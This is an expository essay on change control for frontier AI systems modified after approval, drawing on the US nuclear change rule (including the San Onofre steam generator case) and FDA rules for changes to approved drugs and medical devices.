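# Change control for frontier AI systems that are modified after approval

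## What an approval covers and how AI systems change after it

Change control is the procedure an organisation uses to identify, assess, authorise and record changes to something already approved. Operators of nuclear plants and makers of drugs and medical devices have long followed such procedures, which separate the changes a company may make on its own from those that first need a regulator's permission. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI of the day, also test and approve their systems before release, but they continue to change them afterwards, much more often than operators change a nuclear reactor.

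Suppose a developer tests a new language model in January. The testers give it hacking tasks in an isolated environment, with a fixed allowance of computing for each task. The model fails nearly all of them and refuses most openly harmful requests. The developer concludes that it would be of little help to an attacker and releases it on that basis. By June, the developer has trained the model further on programming work. A business customer has given it a web browser and memory that carries over between jobs, and lets it use ten times as much computing per task. The January conclusion may no longer hold after these changes.

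Nobody can tell from the January results whether the June system is as harmless as the January one. The further training altered the network that produced the refusals. The system could previously only give advice, but with the browser it can act on that advice. Because it now has a memory, it no longer starts every job in the state that the testers examined. It may also have failed some of the January tasks only because it ran out of budget.

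### What an approval rests on

An approval is a decision, by a regulator or by the developer itself, that people may use a system under stated conditions. It rests on a description of the system, an analysis of how a system fitting that description will behave, and the conditions of use. *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the section of the US Code of Federal Regulations that governs changes to reactors, explicitly defines an approved facility as the equipment in the plant's safety analysis report, the requirements that equipment must meet, and the evaluations showing that it will do its job. The section also covers procedures, including the operators' assumed response times. It defines a change as any addition, modification or removal that affects a design function, the means of performing or controlling it, or an evaluation behind it. Replacing only the calculation that shows the plant's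 pumps are sufficient may therefore count as a change, even if the pumps stay the same. By analogy, an AI developer who replaces the tests used to evaluate a model may also have made a change, even if the model is the same.

Change control protects the link between these parts. If the plant changes but its description does not, the analysis no longer applies to the actual plant. The nuclear rule dates from 1962. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the American regulator, later moved to clarify the rule, partly because of what it had learned about keeping plants consistent with their written descriptions, according to the NRC's *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, Changes, Tests, and Experiments*.

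The written description has to set a baseline, which is the recorded state of the system, including its safeguards and conditions of use, to which the approval applies. This record is important for AI because a language model can give different answers to the same question even when nothing has changed. Agents are AI systems that act in many steps with little supervision. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), a provider cannot distinguish a real shift in an agent's behaviour from ordinary variation unless it has bounded the agent's choice of tools and memory updates and can replay them.

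The fullest form of the analysis is a safety case, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Some developers write a shorter equivalent. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. The conditions are the useful part for change control because they amount to a list of changes to watch for.

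### The parts of an AI system that can change

Of the terms used here, "model" has the loosest everyday meaning. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews several dozen official and academic definitions and finds that most blur the boundary between model and system. It proposes a narrow definition of a model as the trained parameters, or weights, together with the architecture needed to run them. A system is one or more models plus an interface to the world and anything else the builder has connected, such as a system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany every conversation), a document store or filters. A small trained adapter added to the weights is therefore part of the model, but the system prompt is not.

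Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, over obscene output because it traced the behaviour to what they had built around the model. They also point out that companies often sell weights, filters and prompt as one package and call it a "model". A statement that "the model has not changed" can therefore be true of the weights even when the product has changed.

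Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further, which changes its weights. A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it plan, call tools, keep notes and act in many steps. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, counts the system prompt as part of the scaffold, along with all the other fixed code. Listing the prompt separately is useful because different people can edit it. In the table below, the developer trains the model, the deployer builds a product on it, and the customer uses that product and can often configure it to some extent.

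| Layer | Example of a change | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Fine-tuning on new data | Developer; deployer or customer, if the developer sells fine-tuning or publishes the weights; the system itself, if it trains in use |
| System prompt | A new rule about what to refuse | Developer, deployer; in some designs the system itself |
| Scaffold | A planning loop, or helper agents | Developer, deployer, customer |
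| Tools and permissions | A browser, or authority to spend money | Deployer, customer; the system itself, if it can write tools |
| Run-time computing | Ten times the budget per task | Developer, deployer, customer |
| Memory | Stored preferences and past cases | The system itself, deployer, customer |
| Safeguards | A looser filter on outputs | Developer, sometimes deployer |
| Serving software | Cheaper, less precise arithmetic | Developer, or the cloud company that hosts the model |
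| Users | From a few vetted partners to the public | Developer, deployer |

The last row includes new users because who the users are is often a condition of the approval, even though adding users changes nothing inside the system. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, only customers approved by the Trump administration could use it (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Opening the model to everyone, with its weights unchanged, would change who can misuse it, and a safety argument that relied on vetted customers would no longer apply.

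Changes that an AI system makes to itself have no close counterpart in a power station. *Instruction-Level Weight Shaping* (2025) describes a design in which a component reads the transcript and the user's rating after a session, then proposes edits to the agent's instructions, its tools and its stored notes on user preferences. The system releases each edit immediately and assesses it afterwards, using the ratings of later sessions.

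This is a form of continual learning, in which a system keeps learning during use, through updated weights or stored memory. Developers have usually trained a language model's weights, frozen them, tested them and then released them, so that users get the same model that was tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes what happens without the freeze, using an imaginary coding assistant that updates its weights from users' reactions. Many users who push back against a refusal have a legitimate reason. The assistant learns this pattern and refuses less and less over thousands of conversations, though nobody has attacked it and no engineer has decided on the change. The article uses "continual learning" only for changes to weights, on the ground that an operator can delete a harmful document from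 stored memory, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful habit from weights. In January 2026, it judged that learning through weights had not yet reached frontier models at scale. Stored memory is already in use at that scale, and it also makes a system behave differently from the one that was tested.

How worrying a change is depends partly on whether anyone can see it and undo it. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tries to put this into a formula for agents that modify themselves. Each layer gets a score

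g = μ × c × (1 − r) / (o + 0.05),

where μ is how often the layer changes, c how strongly it affects the rest of the system, r how reversible it is and o how easily people can observe it, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent's written description of itself changes most often and yet scores 0.02, because anyone can read it and restore the old text. Memory scores 0.61 and weights 0.90. Tallam chose the inputs by judgement, so the scores only illustrate an ordering, but the ordering is plausible, and it suggests that the number of edits is a poor guide to the amount of risk.

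*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) traces how developers have been moving abilities out of the weights and into memory, stored skills and scaffolds. An approval that describes only the weights therefore covers a shrinking share of what determines behaviour. It also leaves out most of the people in the table's right-hand column. The developer may never learn that a customer has attached a browser to the model. Lee and colleagues observe that a model supplier can also update its model without notice after a business has assured a product that uses it.

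### Two errors

A procedure for sorting changes can fail by requiring review of a harmless change or by missing a dangerous one. Nearly all disputes about where to set the threshold are about which error is worse.

Needless review wastes time and money. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), on government agencies' use of AI in decisions, warns that requiring full process for every minor adjustment would freeze deployment, and proposes reserving it for changes that significantly affect outcomes, reasoning or the people concerned. Delay can also reduce safety, because some changes are repairs, such as a filter that blocks a newly discovered attack but protects nobody until it is approved. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) accepts that strict gates slow useful updates and suggests tight control over high-impact tools and lighter control over assistants that can only read.

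Skipping a review may do no harm, or it may allow a catastrophe. OpenAI's framework concerns harms on the scale of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident. If a review costs $100,000 and would certainly find any danger, it is worth the money whenever the chance that the change has made a $1 billion loss possible exceeds 1 in 10,000. A threshold that low favors reviewing almost every change, but a developer that makes a hundred changes a month would then spend $10 million a month on reviews, and nobody knows how to estimate a probability of 1 in 10,000 for a reworded prompt.

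The two errors are also linked. Reviewers are scarce, and some people who test frontier models say they now get far less time with each one before release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Reviewing harmless changes leaves less time for dangerous ones, so beyond some point a stricter rule will cause reviewers to miss more of them.

### Who gives the approval

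At the end of 2026, the decision to approve a frontier AI system rests mostly with its developer. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides, according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The American government's role is growing. The June 2026 executive order in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) provides for voluntary government access before release and disclaims any licensing requirement. Ten days later, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the practice now amounts to licensing. Three bills before Congress would let the government block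 dangerous models, one of them by requiring approval for each release, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

### How frontier AI differs from a reactor or a drug

Whether procedures from older industries can work for AI depends on how much three differences matter. The most obvious is pace. A reactor operator must report, at least every 24 months, the changes it made without prior approval, while a self-editing agent may change after every session. OpenAI also noted in 2025 that it could improve whole models more often than before, sometimes without a major new training run. Developers can partly offset this faster pace by keeping an exact copy of the earlier weights and running the same tests on the old and new versions, which a plant operator cannot do with a reactor.

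The effects of changing an AI system are also much harder for engineers to predict than those of changing a conventional engineered system. Lee and colleagues contrast AI with the classical safety case, which depends on well-understood components that give the same output for the same input. Developers discover a language model's abilities by testing it after training, and the tests can miss some. OpenAI treats a single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better scaffolds may draw out more. A small edit may therefore have a large effect or none. The contrast with drugs is weaker, since chemists cannot predict everything a drug does from its formula, and drug regulators have long relied on trials to find out.

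Language models are also harder to recheck after a change because they are general-purpose. A reactor makes heat and a drug treats named conditions, so a reviewer knows which functions to check. The same language model can answer a medical question, write a poem and debug a program without any change to the system around it, and no test suite covers everything people do with it. Developers therefore assess only some risks. OpenAI's framework assesses four kinds of severe risk: cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. An approval based on such an assessment covers only those risks, so an update could make the model's medical advice much worse without affecting anything the approval covers.

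## How a nuclear plant decides whether a change needs approval

Under 10 CFR 50.59, American nuclear companies decide for themselves which changes to their reactors need NRC approval. A company must obtain a licence amendment from the NRC before making any change that would alter the technical specifications (the operating limits written into the plant's licence) or meet any of eight criteria. It may make other changes on its own.

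The rule determines who has to review a change, not whether the change is safe. Most plants follow *Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (2000), known as NEI 96-07, from the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute. Under this guidance, engineers should establish that a change is safe before they apply the rule, so a safe change may still need approval. Until 1999, the rule called a change that needed approval an "unreviewed safety question". The NRC dropped the term that year because it led people to confuse whether a change needs approval with whether it is safe, according to the notice that amended the rule.

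### The baseline and the first check

The baseline for judging a change is the plant's final safety analysis report. It describes the design, the limits on operation and a set of accidents the plant must withstand, such as a burst pipe. For each accident, analysts calculate the radiation dose people would receive and how well three barriers would hold back radioactive material: the metal cladding around the fuel, the reactor's cooling system and the containment building.

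The company must update the report periodically. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the baseline also includes every change the company has evaluated under the rule since the last update, so an engineer who works only from the last submitted copy may be using the wrong baseline. The NRC is supposed to check the updates but has often been slow. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee’s Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014) examined 21 recent updates and found that project managers had reviewed five within the required 90 days and had taken more than a year to review nine.

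When engineers propose a change, they first check whether a more specific regulation covers it, as one does for security and emergency plans. Ordinary maintenance also falls outside the rule if it returns the plant to its previous state. Every other change goes to screening, a quick check of whether it could harm a function that the safety analysis relies on.

Replacing the bolts on a pressure-relief disk with different bolts of equal strength passes this check, so the company can go ahead. A change to staff schedules can fail it, even if the equipment stays the same. In one of the Nuclear Energy Institute's examples, a plant moves from 8-hour to 12-hour shifts, so staff make their rounds every six hours instead of every four. The safety analysis assumes that a burst high-pressure pipe goes unnoticed for at most four hours, so the new schedule needs a full evaluation.

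Engineers also have to trace indirect effects. The safety analysis report may describe an emergency generator but not a relay that serves it. Inspection guidance in the NRC's *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001) warns that a word search of the report could miss such connections. An engineer who cannot rule out an adverse effect must carry out the full evaluation.

Most changes are screened out before a full evaluation. A typical reactor has about 475 screenings a year and only about five full evaluations, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General. That keeps the workload manageable, but screening mistakes are the easiest to overlook because companies do not have to report the changes they screen out.

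### The eight criteria

In a full evaluation, engineers compare the change with the eight criteria and write down their reasoning. The table lists the criteria in plain words. Most of the examples are adapted from the Nuclear Energy Institute, but the fourth is a simple illustration.

| The company needs an amendment if... | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. An accident already analysed becomes more than minimally more frequent | Emergency power becomes twice as likely to fail, which would probably make a total loss of power over 10% more frequent |
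| 2. Safety equipment becomes more than minimally more likely to malfunction | The plant keeps one backup pump where it had two |
| 3. An accident already analysed would give people a more than minimally higher dose | New ventilation raises the calculated control-room dose after a major leak from 4 to 4.5 rem, against a limit of 5 |
| 4. A malfunction already analysed would give people a more than minimally higher dose | A weaker standby filter lets more radiation through when the main filter fails |
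| 5. An accident of a different type becomes possible | Several steam generator tubes could now plausibly burst at once, which analysts had considered too unlikely to include |
| 6. Safety equipment could malfunction with a different result | A new vent line could leave voids in an emergency cooling system |
| 7. The plant would exceed or alter a design limit for one of the three barriers | After finding corrosion, the company lowers the containment's design pressure from 55 to 48 pounds per square inch |
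| 8. The company departs from the method of analysis in the safety report | Engineers assume that pipes damp earthquake vibrations more strongly, which lowers the calculated stresses |

A new cause of failure does not by itself meet the sixth criterion. If a replacement pump can break in an unfamiliar way, but the worst result is still a stopped pump, the existing analysis covers it. Under the second criterion, engineers must still consider whether the new weakness makes a stoppage more likely.

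The seventh criterion has no allowance for minimal changes. When the NRC was drafting it, the Nuclear Energy Institute argued that designers had already built caution into the barrier limits and that plants routinely ran close to them, so a "minimal" change would mean little. Travers (1999), then the NRC's senior staff official, reports this argument in *Plans for Final Rule*.

A company cannot use an improvement on one criterion to offset a worse result on another. A change that makes an accident more likely but less harmful still needs an amendment because of the higher likelihood. Engineers must also evaluate each change on its own, unless the changes depend on one another, as when a larger pump needs more cooling water. Otherwise, as the NRC explains, a company could use an improvement in one place to avoid review of a deterioration in another.

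For each change that it evaluates and makes without an amendment, the company must keep a written evaluation explaining why the change did not need one. The NRC does not accept a checklist. The company keeps records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, and records of procedure changes and tests for five years. At least every 24 months, it must send the NRC a report that briefly describes each change and summarises the evaluation. The NRC Office of the Inspector General found that only two of the NRC reviews it examined mentioned these reports, and that one project manager thought another group was reading them.

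### How large an increase is minimal

The rule does not define "more than a minimal increase". In 1998, the NRC's commissioners told their staff to allow minimal increases, a standard meant to be looser than "negligible". The staff tried to set a numerical limit. Travers reports that they found no meaningful value that would work for every accident and malfunction, and that nobody could tell minimal from negligible when an evaluation rested on judgement alone, as most did.

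The Nuclear Energy Institute's guidance gives numerical limits for companies that do calculate the change in risk. An increase in the frequency of an accident is minimal if it is no more than 10%, or if the accident remains rarer than about one in a million per year. A piece of equipment may become up to twice as likely to malfunction, but doubling the failure rate of an important system would usually also exceed the 10% limit on accidents.

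For radiation doses, the size of a minimal increase depends on how much room the plant has left. If D is the dose that the company currently calculates for an accident and L is the regulatory limit, then

largest minimal increase = 0.1 × (L − D).

The new dose must also stay within a lower guideline that the NRC sets for each kind of accident. Suppose a plant calculates that an accident in which workers damage fuel while moving it would give a thyroid dose of 50 rem (a unit of radiation dose) at the edge of the site. The limit is 300 rem and the guideline is 75. The calculated dose is 250 rem below the limit, and the plant may add up to a tenth of that difference, or 25 rem. A change that raises the dose to 70 rem adds only 20 and stays below the guideline, so the company can make it without asking the NRC for approval.

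If the plant starts at 25 rem and a change would raise the dose to 65 rem, the company needs an amendment even though the final dose is lower than in the first case, because the increase of 40 rem exceeds the 27.5 rem that the formula allows. The guide thus limits the size of each increase as well as the final dose.

The company recalculates the room it has left after every change, so two unrelated changes of 20 rem each could take the same plant from 25 to 45 and then to 65 rem without an amendment. The 75 rem guideline would eventually stop the increases, but without such a fixed ceiling, limiting each change would still allow a lot of gradual worsening.

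### Why a new method of analysis needs approval

The eighth criterion applies even when the plant itself does not change. Suppose a containment building has a pressure limit of 50 pounds per square inch (psi), and the approved calculation predicts a peak of 45 psi in the worst accident. Engineers want to adopt a revised calculation that predicts 40 psi. The building is no stronger, but the calculated margin grows from 5 to 10 psi, and the company could then use the extra margin to make physical changes that need no amendment. The company must therefore obtain approval for the revised calculation before using it.

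If the revised calculation predicted 48, the company could adopt it without approval. The guidance treats this result as conservative because it leaves less room for later changes.

The rule has two exceptions. A company may revise part of a method if the results are "essentially the same", meaning that any difference is within the calculation's normal error. For example, the same program might give answers that differ by less than 1% when run on a different computer. The company may also switch to another method that the NRC has already approved "for the intended application". It must then adopt the whole method and follow its conditions, because combining the most favourable assumptions of two approved methods would create a new, unapproved method.

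### Why the NRC rewrote the rule in 1999

Under the old wording, a company needed approval if a change *might* increase the probability or consequences of an accident, or if it reduced a "margin of safety". Taken literally, this covered any increase, however small. The industry published guidance in 1989 that many companies adopted, but the NRC's staff could not endorse it because parts of it, including its treatment of small increases, conflicted with the rule. The NRC (1997) found that its staff and the companies differed in how they interpreted the rule and how they expected it to be applied.

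The disagreement became urgent in 1996 because of Millstone, a three-reactor plant in Connecticut. Its operator had routinely moved one reactor's entire core into the spent fuel pool during refuelling, although the safety analysis report treated moving about a third of the core as normal. All three reactors were out of service by that spring, and the NRC began to examine how well other plants matched their reports. Engineers compare each change with the report's description of the plant, and at Millstone that baseline was already inaccurate.

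Companies had the opposite complaint, that the old rule required approval for too many changes. The Nuclear Energy Institute describes many applications for changes with little or no effect on the plant, and says companies abandoned some beneficial changes once they learned they would need an amendment. This is the industry's own account, but the NRC accepted the general point, and its new rule allowed minimal increases in risk without approval.

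The NRC also had to replace the test based on a margin of safety. The institute proposed protecting the limits of the three barriers and controlling the methods companies use to show they meet those limits. According to Travers, the NRC's staff feared that this was too narrow and wanted to include the systems that protect the barriers, such as emergency cooling. The seventh criterion of the final rule covers only the barrier limits, which is close to what the industry had asked for. The other criteria cover the systems that protect the barriers.

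### San Onofre

The most serious dispute about the new rule concerned San Onofre, a plant in southern California with two operating reactors. Its operator, Southern California Edison, needed to replace the steam generators. These are tall heat exchangers in which hot water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils the water outside them. The tubes also keep radioactive water out of the steam.

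Edison hired Mitsubishi Heavy Industries to build the replacements and told the NRC in 2006 that it would install them under 10 CFR 50.59. Each new generator had 9,727 tubes, compared with 9,350 in the old ones, and a new design for the bars that stop the tubes from vibrating. Edison applied for amendments on two points, the rules for inspecting and repairing tubes and the peak containment pressure after an accident. The NRC granted them in 2009 but never reviewed the whole replacement for approval. This was the usual practice. By 2014, 53 plants had replaced their steam generators under the rule and only six had done so after an amendment, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General.

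On January 31, 2012, one of the new generators leaked after 11 months of operation. Inspectors found that tubes had been rubbing against one another, and eight later failed pressure tests. Edison and Mitsubishi traced the damage to a kind of vibration that starts when fluid flows past tubes with too little support. Mitsubishi's computer models had miscalculated the flow, so the tubes were much closer to vibrating than the designers believed.

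According to the NRC, Edison proposed to restart the less damaged reactor at no more than 70% power for up to 150 days. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, argued that the company needed an amendment, and in May 2013 a licensing board ruled that the restart plan was a de facto amendment. Edison closed both reactors the next month, citing the cost of a long and uncertain regulatory process. Supporters of nuclear power saw the case as evidence of how opponents use such procedures to shut down plants. Atomic Insights' *FOE’s manipulative legal strategy for closing nuclear reactors* argues this forcefully.

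The NRC concluded that Edison had not needed an amendment for the new generators. The NRC's *Revised Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206*, issued in October 2015, identifies one minor violation of the change rule. Edison had changed a method for calculating stresses, and its written evaluation did not show that the NRC had approved the new method for that purpose, although the NRC decided that suitable approval did exist. The NRC attributed the leak to Edison's failure to verify the design, which was a more serious violation of a separate requirement.

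The NRC Office of the Inspector General concluded that there was "no assurance" that the NRC's 2009 inspection team had been right about Edison's evaluation. An inspector had looked at the evaluation as one of 35 items in a routine sample, and the team had found nothing wrong. Specialists who read the same documents after the closure found that some conclusions had too little support, and that Edison had not listed some changes of method that it should have considered for screening. The Office also noted that the NRC had accepted the stress method because it had been approved for "similar" applications at other plants, whereas the rule requires approval for the "intended" application.

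A full review might have caught the fault. A former deputy administrator of the NRC's regional office told the Inspector General that Edison should have requested an amendment, and that the NRC would not have approved the design. The questions specialists later raised lend this some support, since their closer reading revealed problems that a routine inspection had missed.

The NRC replied that the change rule had no bearing on the cause. Companies are supposed to verify a design before they apply the rule, and nobody had recognised the error when Edison did its evaluation. This reply is persuasive about the rule, but it does not answer the former official, who was predicting what extra reviewers would have noticed. To find the fault, those reviewers would have had to question Mitsubishi's flow calculations or run their own. The specialists' findings concerned gaps in the evaluation and the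 choice of methods, and do not show that anyone would have done either. A full review would probably have improved the chances of finding the fault, but nobody knows by how much.

A company decides whether a change needs review by predicting its effects, so a wrong prediction can make a review seem unnecessary. Edison had no reason to report a higher risk of tube failure because the models did not predict one. An AI developer would be in the same position if its tests missed a dangerous new ability.

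Friends of the Earth also objected that Edison had asked bidders for a design it could install without an amendment. The NRC saw nothing wrong with this, because guidance it had approved lets a company redesign a change to avoid needing approval. This encourages companies to choose smaller changes, which is good if the criteria correctly identify the changes that need approval. It also gives companies a reason to favour calculations that make a large change look small.

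After its own review, the NRC (2015) kept the eight criteria and listed 17 actions on eight topics, including better assurance that plants comply with the rule.

### The 2026 proposal

In July 2026, the NRC proposed loosening the rule in two ways, as part of a wider revision that President Trump ordered in 2025. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* estimates that the whole revision would save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion. The NRC took comments until August 31, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). A final rule may differ from the proposal.

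One proposed change would let companies use quantitative risk results to show that an increase in accident frequency or the likelihood of malfunctions is minimal. These results usually come from a probabilistic risk assessment, in which analysts estimate how often each component fails and combine the estimates to find the probability of an accident. The industry guidance already allows these calculations as one tool among several, but the proposal would write their use into the regulation. In June 2026, the NRC endorsed a risk-based industry method as an alternative to the eight criteria, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide*.

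The NRC's own staff raised the main objection in 1999. According to Travers, they believed that greater use of risk assessments would require more fundamental changes to the rule, possibly including criteria to preserve defence in depth, the practice of having several independent layers of protection. A plant might remove one layer and calculate only a tiny increase in risk, but that result would be reliable only if its estimates for the remaining layers were right. Risk assessments would make decisions more consistent, but they would not account for faults that the analysts had left out. For example, an assessment that assumed the tubes at San Onofre were sound would have missed the risk of their failure.

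The other change concerns the eighth criterion. A company could adopt new methods of analysis that now need NRC review, provided that it had an acceptable programme of verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. Verification means checking that a computer program solves its equations correctly, validation means comparing its predictions with measurements, and uncertainty quantification means estimating how far the predictions could be wrong. A proposed new section, 10 CFR 50.221, would set the requirements. The NRC would then judge the company's process for checking methods and leave the individual methods to the company. The FDA takes a similar approach when it authorises some changes to medical devices in advance.

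There is a good case for this approach, because simulation methods improve faster than a regulator can review them, and a company that must wait for approval may keep using a cruder calculation. A serious validation programme might even have helped at San Onofre, if it had required Mitsubishi to compare its flow model with measurements from similar generators. But under the proposal, the company that benefits from a more favourable result would also decide whether the method behind it was sound. The NRC would have to inspect the programme closely enough to catch wrong decisions, and its inspectors had passed Edison's evaluation in 2009.

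## How the FDA sorts changes to approved drugs and devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices in the United States, sorts changes into more categories than the NRC does. A nuclear company either needs an amendment before it makes a change or doesn't. Depending on the change, a drug company must wait for approval, wait 30 days, send the FDA a notice and start at once, or describe the change in its next annual report. Device makers have a similar range of routes, and riskier changes generally require more evidence.

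### Drugs

A drug's approved application describes its ingredients, how the company makes and tests it, its packaging and its label. *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* (21 CFR 314.70, eCFR) requires the company to notify the FDA of every change to these conditions, apart from variations the application already allows. The company must also assess the effects of a manufacturing change before it distributes the altered drug. How it must notify the FDA depends on the change's potential to harm the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency, as far as these affect safety or effectiveness.

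A major change is one with a "substantial" potential for harm, and the company needs the FDA's approval before it distributes the new version. For example, a new method of sterilising an injected drug is a major change because a failure could leave the drug contaminated. The company must describe the change, the studies it carried out and the data they produced.

A manufacturer must notify the FDA of a moderate change at least 30 days before distributing the changed product. For example, the maker of a protein drug might use different equipment to finish the drug in larger batches. The maker sends the FDA much the same information as for a major change. It may start distribution 30 days after the FDA receives the notice, unless the FDA replies that the change needs approval or that information is missing.

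For some moderate changes, a company can make the change as soon as the FDA receives the notice. These include adding a test that gives more assurance of the drug's quality and strengthening most kinds of warning on the label. If the FDA later rejects a manufacturing change, it can order the company to stop distributing the drug.

A minor change, such as reducing an ingredient that affects only the drug's colour, goes into the annual report with the date of the change and any test results. Much of this scheme dates from the FDA's *Supplements and Other Changes to an Approved Application* (2004), which implemented a 1997 law.

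The 30-day notice gives the FDA a chance to object to a change without making the company wait for a formal decision. If the company has put the change in too low a category, reviewers can correct the mistake before patients take the altered drug. The nuclear rule has no similar notice, so the NRC learns of a change made without an amendment only afterwards, if at all. The FDA's advantage depends on someone reading the notice in time, because the change goes ahead if the office is too overloaded to read it.

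The drug rule also delays changes that tighten quality controls less than changes that loosen them. A company can add a quality test as soon as the FDA receives notice, but it usually needs prior approval to drop one from the approved specifications. Under a similar rule, an AI developer could tighten a filter as soon as it notified the regulator, but would have to wait for approval to loosen it.

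### High-risk devices

Pacemakers and other high-risk devices need premarket approval (PMA), which requires the maker to submit clinical data from patients. Under 21 CFR 814.39, the maker generally submits later changes that affect safety or effectiveness to the FDA as supplements to that approval. According to the FDA's *PMA Supplements and Amendments*, the type of submission depends mainly on the data needed to show that the changed device is safe and effective.

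| Route | Typical change | Evidence | When the maker may proceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel-track supplement | A new medical use, or a significant change in design or performance | Substantial clinical data, which outside advisers may also review | After approval |
| 180-day supplement | A significant change to components, materials, design or software | Usually only new laboratory or animal tests | After approval |
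| Real-time supplement | A minor change to design, software or labelling | Data that the maker and the FDA review together, for example in a meeting | After approval |
| Special supplement | A stronger warning, or an extra quality check | A full explanation of the reasons | Once the FDA acknowledges the supplement |
| 30-day notice | A new manufacturing method | A summary of the supporting data | After 30 days, unless the FDA finds the notice inadequate |
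| Periodic report | An editorial change to the label | A report that describes the change, which must not affect safety or effectiveness | At once |

For a 180-day supplement, the FDA generally expects the clinical data behind the original approval to apply to the changed device. This is reasonable if the two devices are alike in the ways that matter to patients, but each further change makes it a little less certain that they are.

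Changes to the same device can go through different routes over its life. The FDA approved the Misago, a stent for arteries in the thigh, in 2015. In October 2024, it received notice of a modified sterilisation cycle, which it accepted about a month later, according to the database entry *P140002 S028*. The maker also submitted a supplement to widen the stent's approved uses, which the FDA approved on July 16, 2026 (FDA, 2026).

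The regulation places the burden of deciding whether a change needs a supplement "primarily on the PMA holder" (the maker), according to the text reproduced by Lexaris, a legal database. The maker may need a completely new PMA if it develops a new generation of the device or wants to treat a different group of patients.

### Devices cleared as equivalent to an earlier one

Most moderate-risk devices reach the market through a less demanding procedure. The maker sends the FDA a notification called a 510(k), and the FDA clears the device if it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

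Under 21 CFR 807.81, a device maker must submit a new 510(k) if a change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or is a major change in its intended use. The maker may not sell the changed device until the FDA clears it. The maker decides whether a change meets this test. If it decides against a submission, it must document the change and show the records to FDA investigators on request. A change needs no new submission if it follows a predetermined change control plan that the FDA has already authorised.

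Companies and the FDA have long disagreed about what counts as a "significant" change. According to the National Law Review, the FDA's 2011 draft replacement for its 1997 guidance caused such an uproar that Congress ordered the agency to withdraw it and start again. The FDA then produced two documents, including *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017).

Under this guidance, a maker can have to submit changes that improve a device as well as changes that make it worse. If an infusion pump has one alarm for a blocked tube, and the maker replaces it with two that show where the blockage is, the maker must submit the change even though it should make the pump safer. This is stricter than the drug rule's treatment of new warnings, because a new safeguard can have faults of its own. In another of the FDA's examples, a laboratory analyser starts to reject invalid sample labels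 automatically, which its operators used to do. If the software misses an invalid label, a patient's results could be lost or replaced by somebody else's.

If the maker's assessment shows that a change could have a significant effect, the maker must submit the change to the FDA, even if all the routine tests then go well. If the assessment shows no such effect but the tests produce unexpected results, the maker must go through the assessment questions again.

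The FDA's test might have led to a review at San Onofre. Edison would have had to ask whether a new design for the tube supports could significantly affect safety, and the reassuring results from the computer models would not have settled that question. But Edison would still have been the one to answer it.

The guidance also explains why software risks are hard to quantify. Engineers can measure how often a mechanical part wears out, but a programming error tends to cause the same failure whenever the same conditions arise, so the usual statistics cannot give its probability. If a maker cannot estimate the overall probability of harm, the FDA advises judging the risk by severity alone.

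Each time the maker changes the device, it must compare the new version with the one the FDA last cleared. Suppose it makes five software changes, each of which delays an alarm slightly. When it assesses the fifth, it must count all five delays, and it must submit the device for a new clearance once the total could be significant. A nuclear company, by contrast, measures each change from a baseline that already includes the earlier ones. The FDA's method is better at catching gradual deterioration, although every new clearance resets the comparison.

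### How a software change goes through the chart

The software guidance contains a decision chart with four main questions. One FDA example is a surgical robot with two sets of sensors that track the movement of its instrument. If their readings differ by more than a fixed amount, the robot treats this as a fault and stops. It sometimes stops when nothing is wrong, which distracts the surgeon, so the maker wants to change the software. The maker could raise the limit on how far the instrument's tip may move before the robot stops, or keep the limit and calculate the movement more accurately.

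1. The first question is whether the change serves only to strengthen cybersecurity and has no other effect. Neither version does, so the maker continues. A simple security patch would usually need only a written record.
2. The maker then asks whether the change only returns the device to the specification that the FDA cleared. Again, neither version does. Many bug fixes would stop here.
3. The third question has two parts. The first is whether the change creates or alters a risk of serious harm that the cleared device does not already control. Assume that the engineers find no such risk. The second is whether the change alters a safeguard against serious harm, or makes a new one necessary. Raising the movement limit does, so the maker must submit a new 510(k), even though its own analysis finds the higher limit safe. The more accurate calculation leaves the limit in place and still detects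 every real fault, so that version continues.
4. Finally, the maker asks whether the change could significantly affect how well the device does its medical job. If the robot operates as well as before, the maker checks a few remaining factors, such as how much code its engineers rewrote, and then records its decision. It does not need a new clearance.

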